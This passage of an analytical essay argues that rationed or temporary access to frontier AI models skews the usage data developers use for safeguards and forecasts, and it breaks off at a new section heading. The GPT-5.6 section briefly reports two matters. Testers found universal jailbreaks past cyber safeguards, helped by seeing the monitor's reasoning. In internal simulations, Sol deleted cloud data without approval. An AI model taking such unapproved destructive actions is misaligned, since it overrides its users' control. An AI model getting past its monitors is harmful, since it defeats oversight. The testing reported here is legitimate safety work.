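# How rationed or temporary access to a frontier AI model skews the usage data its developer relies on

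## How access is rationed and what developers learn from early use

Suppose an AI company makes its newest model free for two weeks. People rush to use it. Some bring their hardest work, some try things they would never pay to try, and a few look for ways to break it before the offer ends. From the logs, the company counts how often users asked for something harmful, how often the model failed, and how many people came back the next day. It uses those counts to set safeguards and decide how much computing capacity to order. Two months later, the model requires an ordinary subscription, different people use it at a different pace, and the counts may no longer reflect how it is used.

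Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, often release them under some restriction. Anthropic ran access windows for Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026, and OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 first as a preview. A company's deployment data are the conversations, safety flags, user reports and usage counts it gathers from real use of a released model. Data from a restricted period may differ from data on ordinary use, meaning use once access is broad, stable and expected to last. No published study directly measures the size and direction of the whole difference, so the idea that rationing skews the data is a hypothesis. Researchers have measured some parts of the difference well, but other parts are inferred.

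### Forms of rationing

Developers limit access in several ways, and they often combine them:

- A staged rollout widens in steps from a small group to everyone.
- A waitlist admits applicants in an order the developer chooses.
- A research preview is an early release offered openly as a trial, from which the developer says it wants to learn.
- Trusted access goes only to vetted people or organisations.
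- An access window is a period with an announced end during which a group may use a model on given terms.
- A usage cap limits how much one user may use a model in a day, week or session.
- Price keeps out anyone for whom the model is not worth the money.

OpenAI widened access to its image generator DALL·E 2 in stages over half a year. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), 200 artists, researchers and trusted users had access in March 2022, and from April the company admitted 1,000 people a week. Paid access then let it admit more than a million. By September, when the waitlist was gone, over 1.5 million users were making more than two million images a day. Usage logs from March and September would therefore cover almost entirely different people using the same product.

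Safety is the reason developers most readily give for limiting access. When OpenAI opened a commercial interface to its text model GPT-3 in 2020, it chose a private beta because it could not anticipate all the consequences of the technology. Computing capacity is another reason, because large models are expensive to run and a company short of chips has to turn some users away or slow the service for everyone. A government may also ask a developer to delay or narrow a release. Companies seldom cite marketing, but it probably matters too, since free trials are a common sales tactic.

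The reason for rationed or temporary access suggests how the usage data will be skewed. Admitting people based on their trustworthiness, as a safety measure, should lower the share of would-be abusers. A capacity limit may reduce how much each person uses the model without changing the mix of users. A promotion attracts people who are curious about the model. These are inferences, and one measure can serve several purposes. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) mentions that rate limits intended to curb spam also helped customers control their spending.

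### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a text generator, and said the company would not release the trained model because of concerns about malicious applications. OpenAI instead published a version 8% of the full model's size. According to MIT Technology Review, it began calling this a "staged release" only in May. The next version was about a quarter of the full size. In August, OpenAI released one with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), about half the full count, and said that a research partner's findings or malicious use of that version could still change its plan to publish the full model. It released the full model in November. The model grew at each stage, but the public could download every version as it appeared. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine and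 sends no usage logs to OpenAI, so the company had to learn from partners and from whatever became public.

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers from June 2020, where it could monitor how approved customers used the model. Applications built on GPT-3 had to pass a review before going live, with questions about how open-ended they were, who would use them and how the applicant would deal with misuse. A separate programme for academics drew tens of thousands of applicants, and OpenAI gave priority to work on fairness and representation, so its selection also influenced which research topics were represented among early users. OpenAI ended the waitlist in November 2021, which it credited to progress on safeguards (OpenAI, 2021).

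OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free public research preview "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses" (OpenAI, 2022). The company also ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. It said it was particularly interested in harmful outputs that could occur in real-world, non-adversarial conditions, which suggests it already saw that people who try to break a model are a poor guide to what other users will experience.

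OpenAI's 2022 review of the GPT-3 years suggests that the company learned a good deal from restricted use. It reports stopping hundreds of actors who tried to misuse the model, often for purposes it had not foreseen or had not expected to be so common, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies. OpenAI had worried most about political disinformation and had capped the length of generated text for that reason, but a pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on policy violations. This is decent evidence that early deployment data correct a developer's guesses about the kinds of misuse to expect, but much weaker evidence about the rates of misuse. Seventeen of the twenty-one months under review fell before the waitlist ended, and the logs from those months don't show what the people still waiting would have done.

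### What the data decide

*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) lists the metadata that can accompany a chat log: timestamps, session identifiers, the system version, errors, refusals, policy violations, and whether the user regenerated or flagged an answer. Some usage data never reaches the model's developer in usable form. According to *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024), when another company builds an application on a model, that company receives its users' data. The firm hosting the model also processes the data, but the application's maker and its users often expect privacy from the host.

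Developers use these records to decide how to screen for misuse. A developer that screens conversations with a classifier, a smaller program that scores them for signs of harm, must choose the score at which it flags or blocks them, and a sensible choice depends on how common real misuse is. Developers also use usage counts to plan capacity, and misuse investigations to change the product and write public reports. OpenAI (2025) says that what it learns from disrupting malicious cyber activity informs its threat models, detection, policies and model behaviour. Usage studies, which economists and policymakers treat as evidence of how people use AI, are based on the same records.

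The newest use of this data is forecasting how often an unreleased model will misbehave. OpenAI takes recent conversations, keeps each one up to a chosen user message (the conversation prefix), and has the unreleased model write the next reply in place of the old model's. It then counts how often the new replies go wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports the company's results for GPT-5.4. Among categories of bad behaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, against 54% for a baseline of deliberately challenging prompts. The paper also finds signs that using only the most recent traffic may reduce the forecasting error, while a longer history may offer broader coverage and more protection against seasonal swings. If the recent weeks include a free trial, the prefixes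 would carry the habits of the trial's users into the forecast for the next model.

### Clio, and who gets to look

Millions of conversations a day are too many for people to read, and users would object if someone did. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic studies usage without having people read the conversations. A language model reads each conversation in a sample and writes short answers to set questions, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Software converts the answers into numerical representations of their meaning and groups similar ones into clusters. A model gives each cluster a title and a summary. The system discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and another model audits the summaries and removes any that still contain private information. Analysts see a map of topics with a count for each.

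In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio sorted them into the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic has used Clio at launches. After an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the ability to operate a computer desktop in October 2024, staff ran Clio on a large sample of the relevant conversations to look for risks they had not thought of, and refined their safety measures as a result.

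Anthropic also uses Clio to tune its safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning conversations were, then compared each cluster's ratings with how often the classifiers flagged it. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). But the classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV and people discussing the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A developer finds such errors only if the people who trigger them are in the sample, so a preview used mostly by professional programmers could miss the Dungeons & Dragons errors.

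The method can miss rare events, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. If a type of misuse occurs ten times in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 cases. With a minimum cluster size of 50, an example figure from *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), the output would omit a cluster of those cases. Anthropic's safety team lifts the minimum for its own investigations and can trace results to accounts, but outside readers of the published summaries can do neither.

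Outsiders have few ways to study how people use AI models. Nicholas called this the "use case information gap" and attributed it to privacy, trade secrets and the embarrassment of revealing what customers do. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) add in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that only AI companies hold the logs, incident reports and internal metrics needed to check a safety claim. The privacy concern is real. Annamalai and colleagues showed on a local copy of Clio that planted conversations could extract a synthetic patient's medical history from the summaries in up to 65% of cases.

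The gap narrowed slightly in August 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published the results of a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR designed their own studies of Claude's users. Anthropic had by then renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights". It believes these are the first public studies that outside researchers have independently run on an AI company's own usage data. The three groups saw only aggregated output, not conversations. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, none of them from Team, Enterprise or API customers (those who reach the model through its programming interface). METR sampled conversations from before and after the release of a new Claude model so that it could compare use in the two periods. This is close to the design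 needed to study early traffic, although METR was studying how much time coding agents save.

Public data can stand in for a developer's own usage data for some purposes. OpenAI found that forecasts made with WildChat, an open collection of chatbot conversations, predicted real failure rates surprisingly well. But WildChat leans towards casual and creative use. Outside teams in Anthropic's pilot discovered this when questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. A general collection also cannot show what a particular group did during two weeks of free access.

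### Two effects in one number

Early users may be different people from later users. The same people may also act differently when access is scarce or about to end. Either effect can change an overall rate in the usage data, and simple algebra separates the two effects.

Divide users into groups. In ordinary use each group produces a share *w* of all conversations and has a misuse rate *r*, here the number of harmful conversations per 100,000. Write *w*_early and *r*_early for the same quantities in the restricted period. The overall rate is the sum over groups of share times rate, so

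early rate − ordinary rate = Σ *w*_early *r*_early − Σ *w r*

Now subtract and add Σ *w*_early *r*, the rate the early users would have shown had they behaved as their groups ordinarily do. Rearranged, the difference becomes

early rate − ordinary rate = Σ (*w*_early − *w*) *r* + Σ *w*_early (*r*_early − *r*)

The first sum, the composition effect, measures how usage differs because different people are using the model, with behaviour held at its ordinary level. The second, the behaviour effect, measures how usage differs because the early users act differently, with the mix of users held fixed. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in two countries when one has an older population.

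In a hypothetical example, software developers make up 80% of early users and 20% of later ones, everyone has the same number of conversations, and scarcity raises each group's misuse rate by half.

| Group | Early share | Ordinary share | Ordinary rate | Early rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 80% | 20% | 2 | 3 |
| Everyone else | 20% | 80% | 10 | 15 |

The early rate is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 5.4 per 100,000, and the ordinary rate is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4. The composition effect is 0.6 × 2 − 0.6 × 10 = −4.8, because early users are mostly people who seldom misuse the model. The behaviour effect is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = +1.8. The two effects add up to −3.0, the full difference between the rates. A company with a million conversations a day that staffed its review team based on the early rate would prepare for 54 harmful conversations a day but receive 84 at the ordinary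 rate.

The two effects work in opposite directions in this example, and they could cancel out. If scarcity multiplied every group's rate by two and a third instead of one and a half, the early rate would match the later rate of 8.4 by coincidence. A match therefore doesn't prove that early users were typical or that scarcity didn't change their behavior. Either effect could also go the other way. Early users might include more people who enjoy attacking a model, and a tight usage cap might leave little room for misuse.

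The split between composition and behaviour depends on which rates and shares we use to calculate it. If we measure the change in composition at the early rates and the change in behaviour with the ordinary shares, the same example gives −7.2 for composition and +4.2 for behaviour. The total is still −3.0, but anyone who quotes one of the parts has to say which version they used.

When the groups are too coarse, any selection they fail to capture is counted as part of the behaviour effect. Suppose software developers have an average misuse rate of 2, but the company vets them for early access and the ones it admits ordinarily have a rate of 1. Scarcity raises that rate to 1.5. An analyst who knows only the average for the profession will see a fall from 2 to 1.5 and conclude that scarcity made software developers more careful, when it actually increased their misuse.

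The shares must also count the same unit as the rates. If the rate is per conversation, *w* has to be a share of conversations, and a usage cap can change that share without adding or removing users, by limiting the heaviest ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* shows an example in which the rate of a model's bad behaviour varied substantially within a single deployment, even with weeks of unusually little data excluded. Those are failures by the model rather than misuse by people, but they suggest that the baseline, "the ordinary rate", may be an average of a rate that changes over time, and that a gap between two particular weeks needn't have anything to do with rationing.

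When the company decides, it has only the early half of the table, which covers who its early users are and what they did. It doesn't yet have the shares and rates for ordinary use, so it has to guess them from earlier models, other products or what it knows about the people it let in first.

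## Who gets access first

How a company picks its first users determines which groups fill the early half of that table. People generally get in by passing a check, waiting on a list, paying, or already being a big customer. Each route skews the data differently by changing the mix of users. The skews described below are relative to ordinary use. Most are inferences from who gets in, since researchers have measured only a few of them, chiefly among paying and long-standing users.

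| Route in | Over-represented | Mostly absent | Misuse rate | Task difficulty | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Established organisations, specialists | Individuals, anonymous users, would-be abusers | Lower | Higher | Unclear |
| Waitlist | Enthusiasts, people who follow AI news | Occasional users, latecomers | Possibly higher | Probably higher | Unclear |
| Paying | Professionals, firms with valuable work | Students, casual users | Probably lower | Higher | Unclear |
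| Already a heavy customer | Experienced users, software companies | Newcomers | Probably lower | Higher | Higher |

Vetting most predictably reduces misuse, because an identity check turns away some people who intend harm, and those who get through know that the developer can trace them. Vetted users also tend to bring specialist work. It is harder to say whether they succeed more often, because they are skilled but their requests are difficult, and questions about viruses or software vulnerabilities set off safeguards. Access conditions, such as letting the developer keep the data, may also deter organisations with confidential work.

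A waitlist favors eager users. During DALL·E 2's staged rollout, anyone who heard about it late could wait months, so the early logs probably came mostly from people who follow AI closely. These people try ambitious things, and some enjoy seeing whether they can break a model. An abuser can join a waitlist with little more than an email address, but a developer can vet applicants by choosing whom to admit from the list, as OpenAI did with academic applicants for GPT-3.

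Payment discourages casual abuse and leaves a billing trail, though it won't stop a fraudster who expects to earn more than the subscription costs. People who pay for a strong model also seem to save it for harder work. In *Learning curves*, the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that paying users of Claude.ai, its chat product, chose the company's strongest model class, Opus, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks but 45% of educational ones. For each extra $10 in the hourly wage of the occupation matched to a task, Opus's share was 1.5 percentage points higher on Claude.ai and 2.8 points higher on the API, where customers pay by the amount of text processed. This compares tasks rather than payers with non-payers, but it suggests that a preview open only to API customers would contain harder tasks than later use.

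### Long-standing users

Anthropic's report compares users by how long they have had an account, though it doesn't isolate heavy customers. "High-tenure" users, who had signed up at least six months before the sample, were 7 percentage points more likely than everyone else to be using Claude for work. They more often went back and forth with the model to improve a result, and less often handed over a whole task. AI research and startup fundraising were among the tasks whose users had the longest average tenure, while newer users' tasks included writing haikus and checking sports scores.

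Veterans' conversations also succeeded more often, by about 5 percentage points, as judged by Claude itself. Veterans may ask for things that Claude does well, so Anthropic compared veterans and newcomers who had made the same narrowly defined kind of request, such as valuing a company. The gap shrank to about 3 points. Also adjusting for the model they chose, their country and whether the use was for work, study or personal life brought it back up to about 4.

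Anthropic suggests that people learn to use Claude by using it, but also discusses two other explanations. People who signed up early may have been more technical to begin with (a cohort effect), and the sample leaves out people who joined a year ago and gave up (survivorship bias).

Survivorship alone can produce a gap of this size. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 70%. Over the next year, 40 of the more successful half stay, but only 20 of the others do. If everyone who remains has the same number of conversations, their average is (40 × 80% + 20 × 60%) / 60, or about 73%. The average has risen by more than 3 points even though no one has improved. Comparing people on the same task doesn't remove this effect, because those who stay may be better at that task than those who left. Anthropic's controls rule out the simple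 explanation that veterans bring different work, but they don't measure skill.

Under all three explanations, a preview full of veterans makes the model look more successful than it would in ordinary use. If every preview user were a veteran and only half of ordinary use came from veterans, a 5-point gap between the success rates of veterans and newcomers would inflate the preview's success rate by 2.5 points. Newcomers should catch up over some months if learning causes the gap, but as a group they may stay behind if the veterans were always better or are the ones who didn't quit.

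The sample's timing adds some doubt, because Anthropic collected it from 5 to 12 February 2026, the week Claude Opus 4.6 was released. A launch may bring back lapsed users and prompt regular ones to spend a few days testing the new model. Controlling for model choice corrects for part of this, but not for any change in how people behaved that week. Only a repeat sample from a week without a launch would show whether the gap is stable.

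The same report shows that the mix of use changed even without rationing. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai use, and the average wage attached to tasks fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90. Anthropic attributes this partly to a rise in sign-ups, which brought in more casual users, and partly to coding work moving to the API. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, which Anthropic partly attributes to winter holidays. Because the mix can shift this much in three months of open access, a company that compares usage during a preview with usage in the months afterward will pick up some of this drift too.

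Early users may also stay longer. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers. They grouped each model's users by starting month and counted how many were still active later. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were active in month five, well above the rates for later starters. With GPT-4o Mini, only the July 2024 launch group stayed in large numbers. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no lasting early group, so starting early doesn't guarantee that users will stay.

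Aubakirova and colleagues propose that some people arrive with a problem that no earlier model could solve, build their systems around the first model that can, and then have little reason to switch. This is plausible, but they had no access to the text of requests, so they couldn't check what the loyal users were doing. People who started later also had newer competing models to try, which could explain why they left sooner. The data end in November 2025, when hardly any of the later Claude and Gemini groups had reached a fifth month, so the comparison must rely mostly on earlier groups.

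The study covers one platform, whose users are disproportionately developers, and leaves out much enterprise use. Employees of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote it, and they recommend that investors treat loyal groups of early users as a sign of lasting advantage. Still, for some models, a company that forecast retention from its launch users would have overestimated it.

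### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI began a limited preview of its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the US government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Partners could use the models through the API and the coding tool Codex, but not in ChatGPT. General release followed on 9 July.

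OpenAI invited only selected organisations that already had an OpenAI account representative, according to its help page *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. It took no individuals and ran no waitlist. A paid ChatGPT plan didn't help, and neither did membership of Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for vetted security researchers and defenders. A security researcher whose identity OpenAI had already verified could therefore be left out.

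Accounts differ on how far the government chose the users. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that customers first had to get clearance from the government, and The Decoder cited a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described approval "on a customer by customer basis". A White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) denied that companies need any permission to release a model. This matters for the data because officials worried about cyberattacks would probably pick different partners than a sales team would. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI said on 7 July it was expanding preview access globally, so the last two days of preview logs may come from a different mix of organisations.

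OpenAI wanted the preview to test whether its safeguards constrain misuse and whether legitimate users can still do their normal work. The safeguards include classifiers that check the model's output as it appears. If they detect a possible violation in a higher-risk case, the system may pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and withhold the answer if the larger model finds it disallowed. A legitimate user may therefore face a delay or a refusal.

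A vetted group can find some of the false alarms that occur in normal work. Partners who write and secure software will run into them in that work and can report them to an account representative. But these partners can't find the false alarms that affect a novelist, a nursing student or anyone else who uses ChatGPT for something harmless that sounds dangerous.

The group's usage reveals very little about misuse. A company whose name OpenAI has given to the government has strong reasons not to attempt a cyberattack with the model. OpenAI should therefore expect to see little misuse in the two weeks whether the safeguards are strong or weak, so its absence is hardly evidence for either. Some misuse could still come through a stolen account, a rogue employee or the customers of a partner that had put GPT-5.6 inside its own product, which the help page leaves to each partner's contract. But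 that misuse needn't resemble what occurs once anyone can sign up.

OpenAI learned about misuse from people it had asked to attack the model. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards on many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the general release, reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of its testing, often within hours. AISI had help that a real attacker lacks, including a view of the monitoring model's reasoning. Even so, the result shows that a lack of problem reports from the preview partners would have been weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because it took people trying to get past them to find the weaknesses.

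### What changed between the two safety documents

OpenAI published one system card with the preview and another on 9 July, so readers can compare the two for anything the company learned in between. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient "for the preview period" in the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) and sufficient for general availability in the later card.

The later card adds the AISI results and an account of four private testing organisations that had been attacking the safeguards since 3 June. OpenAI says it addressed all the private testers' findings before launch and worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI expects more testing to turn up similar ones. The card also adds a warning about friction for users. OpenAI estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models,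 so it offers users an easy way to retry a blocked request on a less capable model. On OpenAI's cybersecurity test set, the monitoring system caught 74.9% of high-risk prompts, up from 71.6% in the earlier card, but its score for the model's responses fell from 81.0% to 79.8% and its overall score from 81.6% to 80.6%. OpenAI gives no reason for these changes.

Neither card describes a change made because of what preview partners did or reported. Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, reports that Altman said the company changed many things before the wide release, but Altman gave no details and linked the changes to discussions with officials. OpenAI may have used partners' feedback without writing about it, since it had promised to use such feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks.

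The forecast of how often Sol would produce disallowed content is the same in both. OpenAI built it from the prefixes of ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and predicted, for instance, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy. The sample was also selective, since it included only text conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data for improvement. But those people were ChatGPT users, the group missing from the preview, so their conversations are a much better guide to ChatGPT use than the partners' would have been.

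OpenAI was similarly careful about data from an even earlier group of users, its own staff. In simulations based on internal coding work, Sol took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase arises because staff widely run the model at its highest reasoning settings, where it is more persistent. The company warns that internal results don't directly measure safety outside the company, because internal and external use differ.

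General release didn't give everyone access either. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) reports that ChatGPT offered Sol only on the paid Plus plan and above. Ordinary use of Sol in ChatGPT therefore comes from subscribers, and a forecast of that use should be based mainly on how subscribers behave.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that the company withheld it from the public. It gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which began with nearly 50 partners (Engadget, *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*). On 2 June it added about 150 more, bringing the total to about 200 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026). Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security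 requirements before getting access, according to the company, as quoted by 9to5Mac (2026).

Nearly everyone in the programme is a defender. Many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations depend on, and Anthropic estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Their misuse rate should be close to zero, and it would be almost no help in estimating the rate among the public.

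Safety flags could be distorted in the opposite direction. A defender checking whether a bug is dangerous may ask for a working exploit, just as an attacker would. As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of the partners' conversations concern vulnerabilities, compared with 1% in ordinary use, and that a classifier wrongly flags 2% of legitimate conversations on the subject. It would raise 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 conversations among the partners and 20 per 100,000 in ordinary use, a fiftyfold difference. An analyst who used flags to measure misuse would conclude that the partners misused the model more than ordinary users did, even if there was almost no misuse among the partners.

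The expansion also changed the mix of partners. 9to5Mac reports that communications and hardware companies are better represented in the larger group, and Bloomberg Government mentions power and healthcare. New partners outnumbered the original ones three to one, so if the pattern of requests changed between April and July, their arrival would be an obvious explanation to consider before any change in how the original partners behaved.

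### Choosing unusual users on purpose

A developer doesn't need typical early users if its purpose is to keep a dangerous model away from attackers or to hear from experts. A working jailbreak proves that the safeguards have a flaw, whoever finds it, and AISI's testers found one in hours that a random sample of ChatGPT users might not have found in months. Defenders who get Mythos Preview before attackers do can fix their code whether or not they resemble later users. A representative preview would have to include some attackers, the people the restrictions are meant to keep out.

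The reply fails when a company uses the same logs to estimate how often something happens, for instance to decide how many reviewers it needs or how readily a classifier should block. OpenAI avoided this problem by basing its ChatGPT forecast on ChatGPT conversations. The preview only partly serves OpenAI's aim of learning whether legitimate users can work normally. One good report from a partner is enough to show that a safeguard blocks a common coding task, but the partners can show how often legitimate users get blocked only for organisations like themselves, working through the API and Codex. Weighting can make up for a group that is scarce in the logs, but not for ChatGPT's users, who had no preview conversations.

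## How caps, deadlines and fear of loss change what people do

Even a typical group of early users could leave misleading logs, because people use a model differently when they can't get as much access as they want or when they expect to lose it. A lasting cap makes them keep choosing which tasks to use the model for. An approaching deadline makes them decide what to get done before it passes. When nobody knows whether access will return, each user has to guess. A single preview can impose all of these pressures at once, but they don't all affect usage in the same way.

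Economists and psychologists have studied how caps, deadlines and fear of loss affect behavior among broadband subscribers and shoppers, and have also studied these effects using café vouchers and jars of cookies. No published study appears to measure how people change their use of an AI model under a cap or before a deadline, so any conclusion about AI usage data drawn from this research is an inference.

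### Choosing tasks under a cap

Suppose a user has a list of tasks for the week, where each task *i* is worth *v*ᵢ to the user and uses *c*ᵢ units of the allowance. Without a cap, the user does every task that is worth the trouble. With a cap, the user gets the most value by ranking tasks by value per unit, *v*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ, and working down the list until the allowance runs out. Economists call the value per unit at this cutoff the "shadow price" of the remaining quota, because it is what one more unit would be worth to the user, even though nobody charges for it. Someone who never comes near the cap has a shadow price of zero and behaves as if there were no cap.

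A cap should therefore remove the least valuable uses, and only among people who would otherwise exceed it. It is tempting to conclude that the remaining tasks will be harder, but that depends on how tight the cap is. Take a hypothetical user with these tasks:

| Tasks | Units | Total value | Value per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five quick technical questions | 5 | 40 | 8 |
| One long debugging job | 10 | 50 | 5 |
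| Five emails to reword | 5 | 15 | 3 |

Without a cap, the user does everything and consumes 20 units. With a cap of 15, the user drops the emails and keeps the questions and the debugging, so the logs show a harder mix of tasks than ordinary use. With a cap of 10, the debugging would use the whole allowance and be worth 50, while the questions and the emails together are worth 55, so the user drops the hardest task and keeps the easiest ones. A developer that saw few long jobs under a tight cap could wrongly conclude that people didn't want to use the model for them.

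The best field evidence on caps comes from home internet use. Nevo, Turner and Williams (2016), in *Usage-Based Pricing and Demand for Residential Broadband*, studied subscribers who paid a monthly fee for a data allowance and an extra charge for each gigabyte beyond it. Data within the allowance is free to use, but each gigabyte used today makes an extra charge later in the month more likely. A subscriber who ignored that risk would use data freely until the allowance ran out. Microeconomic Insights' *Demand for residential broadband*, a plain-language account of the study, explains that the effective price of a gigabyte, called the shadow price, therefore lies between zero and the extra charge, depending on the days left and the allowance already used. If the charge were $10 and the subscriber put the chance of going over at 30%, another gigabyte today would cost about $3 in expectation.

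Subscribers responded to these changes in the shadow price. Nevo and colleagues used the responses to estimate what people would pay for different plans, then simulated demand under other pricing schemes. In the simulations, usage-based pricing eliminated low-value traffic, as the quota model predicts. That result depends on the estimated model, because the researchers inferred the traffic's value from when and how much people used. Malone, Turner and Williams, in *Usage-Based Pricing of Residential Broadband*, tracked more than 75,000 subscribers and found that such pricing reduced usage, and limited its growth, among the heaviest users. If AI caps work similarly, heavy users will drop their low-value tasks first and make up a smaller share of the logs than they would without caps.

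Two differences weaken the comparison between AI subscriptions and broadband plans. Many AI caps stop the user instead of charging more, so the harm from running out depends on the value of whatever the user has to postpone. Users may also find it hard to predict how much of their allowance a request will consume. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026), a first-person account of using AI to write mathematics in a form that a computer can check, describes hitting the limits of a $200-a-month plan two weeks in a row. The allowance ran out about half a day early in the first week. In the second it ran out three days early, for what the account calls "probably multiple factors". Users who can't predict how much they will use can't follow the quota model closely, and may save too much or run out by accident.

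A weekly reset also creates a small deadline. Someone with plenty of allowance left on the last day loses nothing by using it, so they may return to low-value tasks such as emails. Someone who has already run out doesn't appear in that day's logs. Under a cap, logs from the day before a reset could therefore skew towards lighter users and less valuable work, even when nobody expects to lose access.

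The effect of a cap should also depend on what it limits. Under a cap on messages, a sensible user will pack several questions into one message and think before sending it. If the cap is on computing, the same user has reason to keep conversations short and choose a setting that uses less computing. Caps that developers describe in the same words could therefore make the average session longer or shorter.

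### The last week of access

Suppose two people use a model with a cap of 50 units a week, and their access is about to end. The heavy user reaches the cap every week. The light user normally uses 20 units but uses 50 in the last week.

| | Normal week | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy user | 50 | 50 |
| Light user | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 70 | 100 |
| Light user's share | 29% | 50% |

Total use rises by 43%, all of it from the light user. A binding cap limits the surge because the heavy user can't increase their use, but the light user's share of use still grows. The heavy user may also replace routine work with an urgent project, which would change the tasks in the logs while leaving that user's total at 50.

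This can change an overall rate even when nobody's individual rate changes. Suppose safety flags come up 10 times per 1,000 units of the light user's work and twice per 1,000 units of the heavy user's. In a normal week the overall rate is (20 × 10 + 50 × 2) / 70, or about 4.3 per 1,000. In the last week it is (50 × 10 + 50 × 2) / 100, or 6. The formula for separating the two effects attributes this increase to composition, because the shares of use changed and the individual rates didn't. But the same two people are using the model, and the deadline caused the change. To measure the deadline's effect, an analyst has to look at each person's volume as well as each group's rates.

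People use things more when a deadline is near, and sometimes more in total than they would with longer access. Shu and Gneezy (2010), in *Procrastination of enjoyable experiences*, gave 64 undergraduates café certificates, half valid for three weeks and half for two months. Ten of the 32 students with the short deadline redeemed theirs, compared with two of the 32 with the long one, although people had predicted that the longer period would lead to more visits. With groups this small, the true size of the gap is very uncertain. The short deadline also didn't make everyone rush, since 22 of the 32 students who had it never redeemed their certificates.

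CUBIC's *#80 Someday Never Comes* summarises other results from the same research. People were less likely to use free film tickets with later expiry dates, and put off using them more when they had more of them. Two-week visitors to a city saw more of its sights, on average, than people who had lived there for a year. Part of that difference is probably because many visitors come to see the sights. The vouchers are better evidence of how deadlines affect behaviour, since students from one group got different deadlines. They suggest that two weeks of access to an AI model could get people to try something they would put off indefinitely if access were permanent. A company that multiplied weekly use during the window by 52 would then overestimate use over a year.

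Deadlines also concentrate use at the end. In *Do Coupon Expiration Dates Affect Consumer Behavior?* (1994), J. Jeffrey Inman and Leigh McAlister examined purchase records for spaghetti sauce and found that coupon redemptions rose again just before the expiry date. The usual assumption had been that redemptions were highest soon after coupons appeared and then kept falling. Inman and McAlister attributed the late rise to shoppers anticipating the regret of missing the saving. If people treated temporary access to a model the same way, use would surge at the start out of curiosity and again before the deadline, with the most ordinary use in between.

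The tasks people do in that final rush may not be the ones they value most. Shu and another researcher, Sharif, have found that people often save a treat for the perfect occasion. In UCLA Anderson Review's example, someone with a free concert pass may skip several good concerts while waiting for a favourite band, then use the pass on a band they hardly care about because it is about to expire. A person with a few uses of a strong model might similarly save them for an important problem and end up using them on whatever is at hand on the last evening. Low-value use late in the window also follows from the quota model, because unused allowance is worthless once the window closes. So the end of a window could bring both the hardest projects, from people who had planned for it, and a good deal of trivial use from people who hadn't.

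### Borrowed from later weeks

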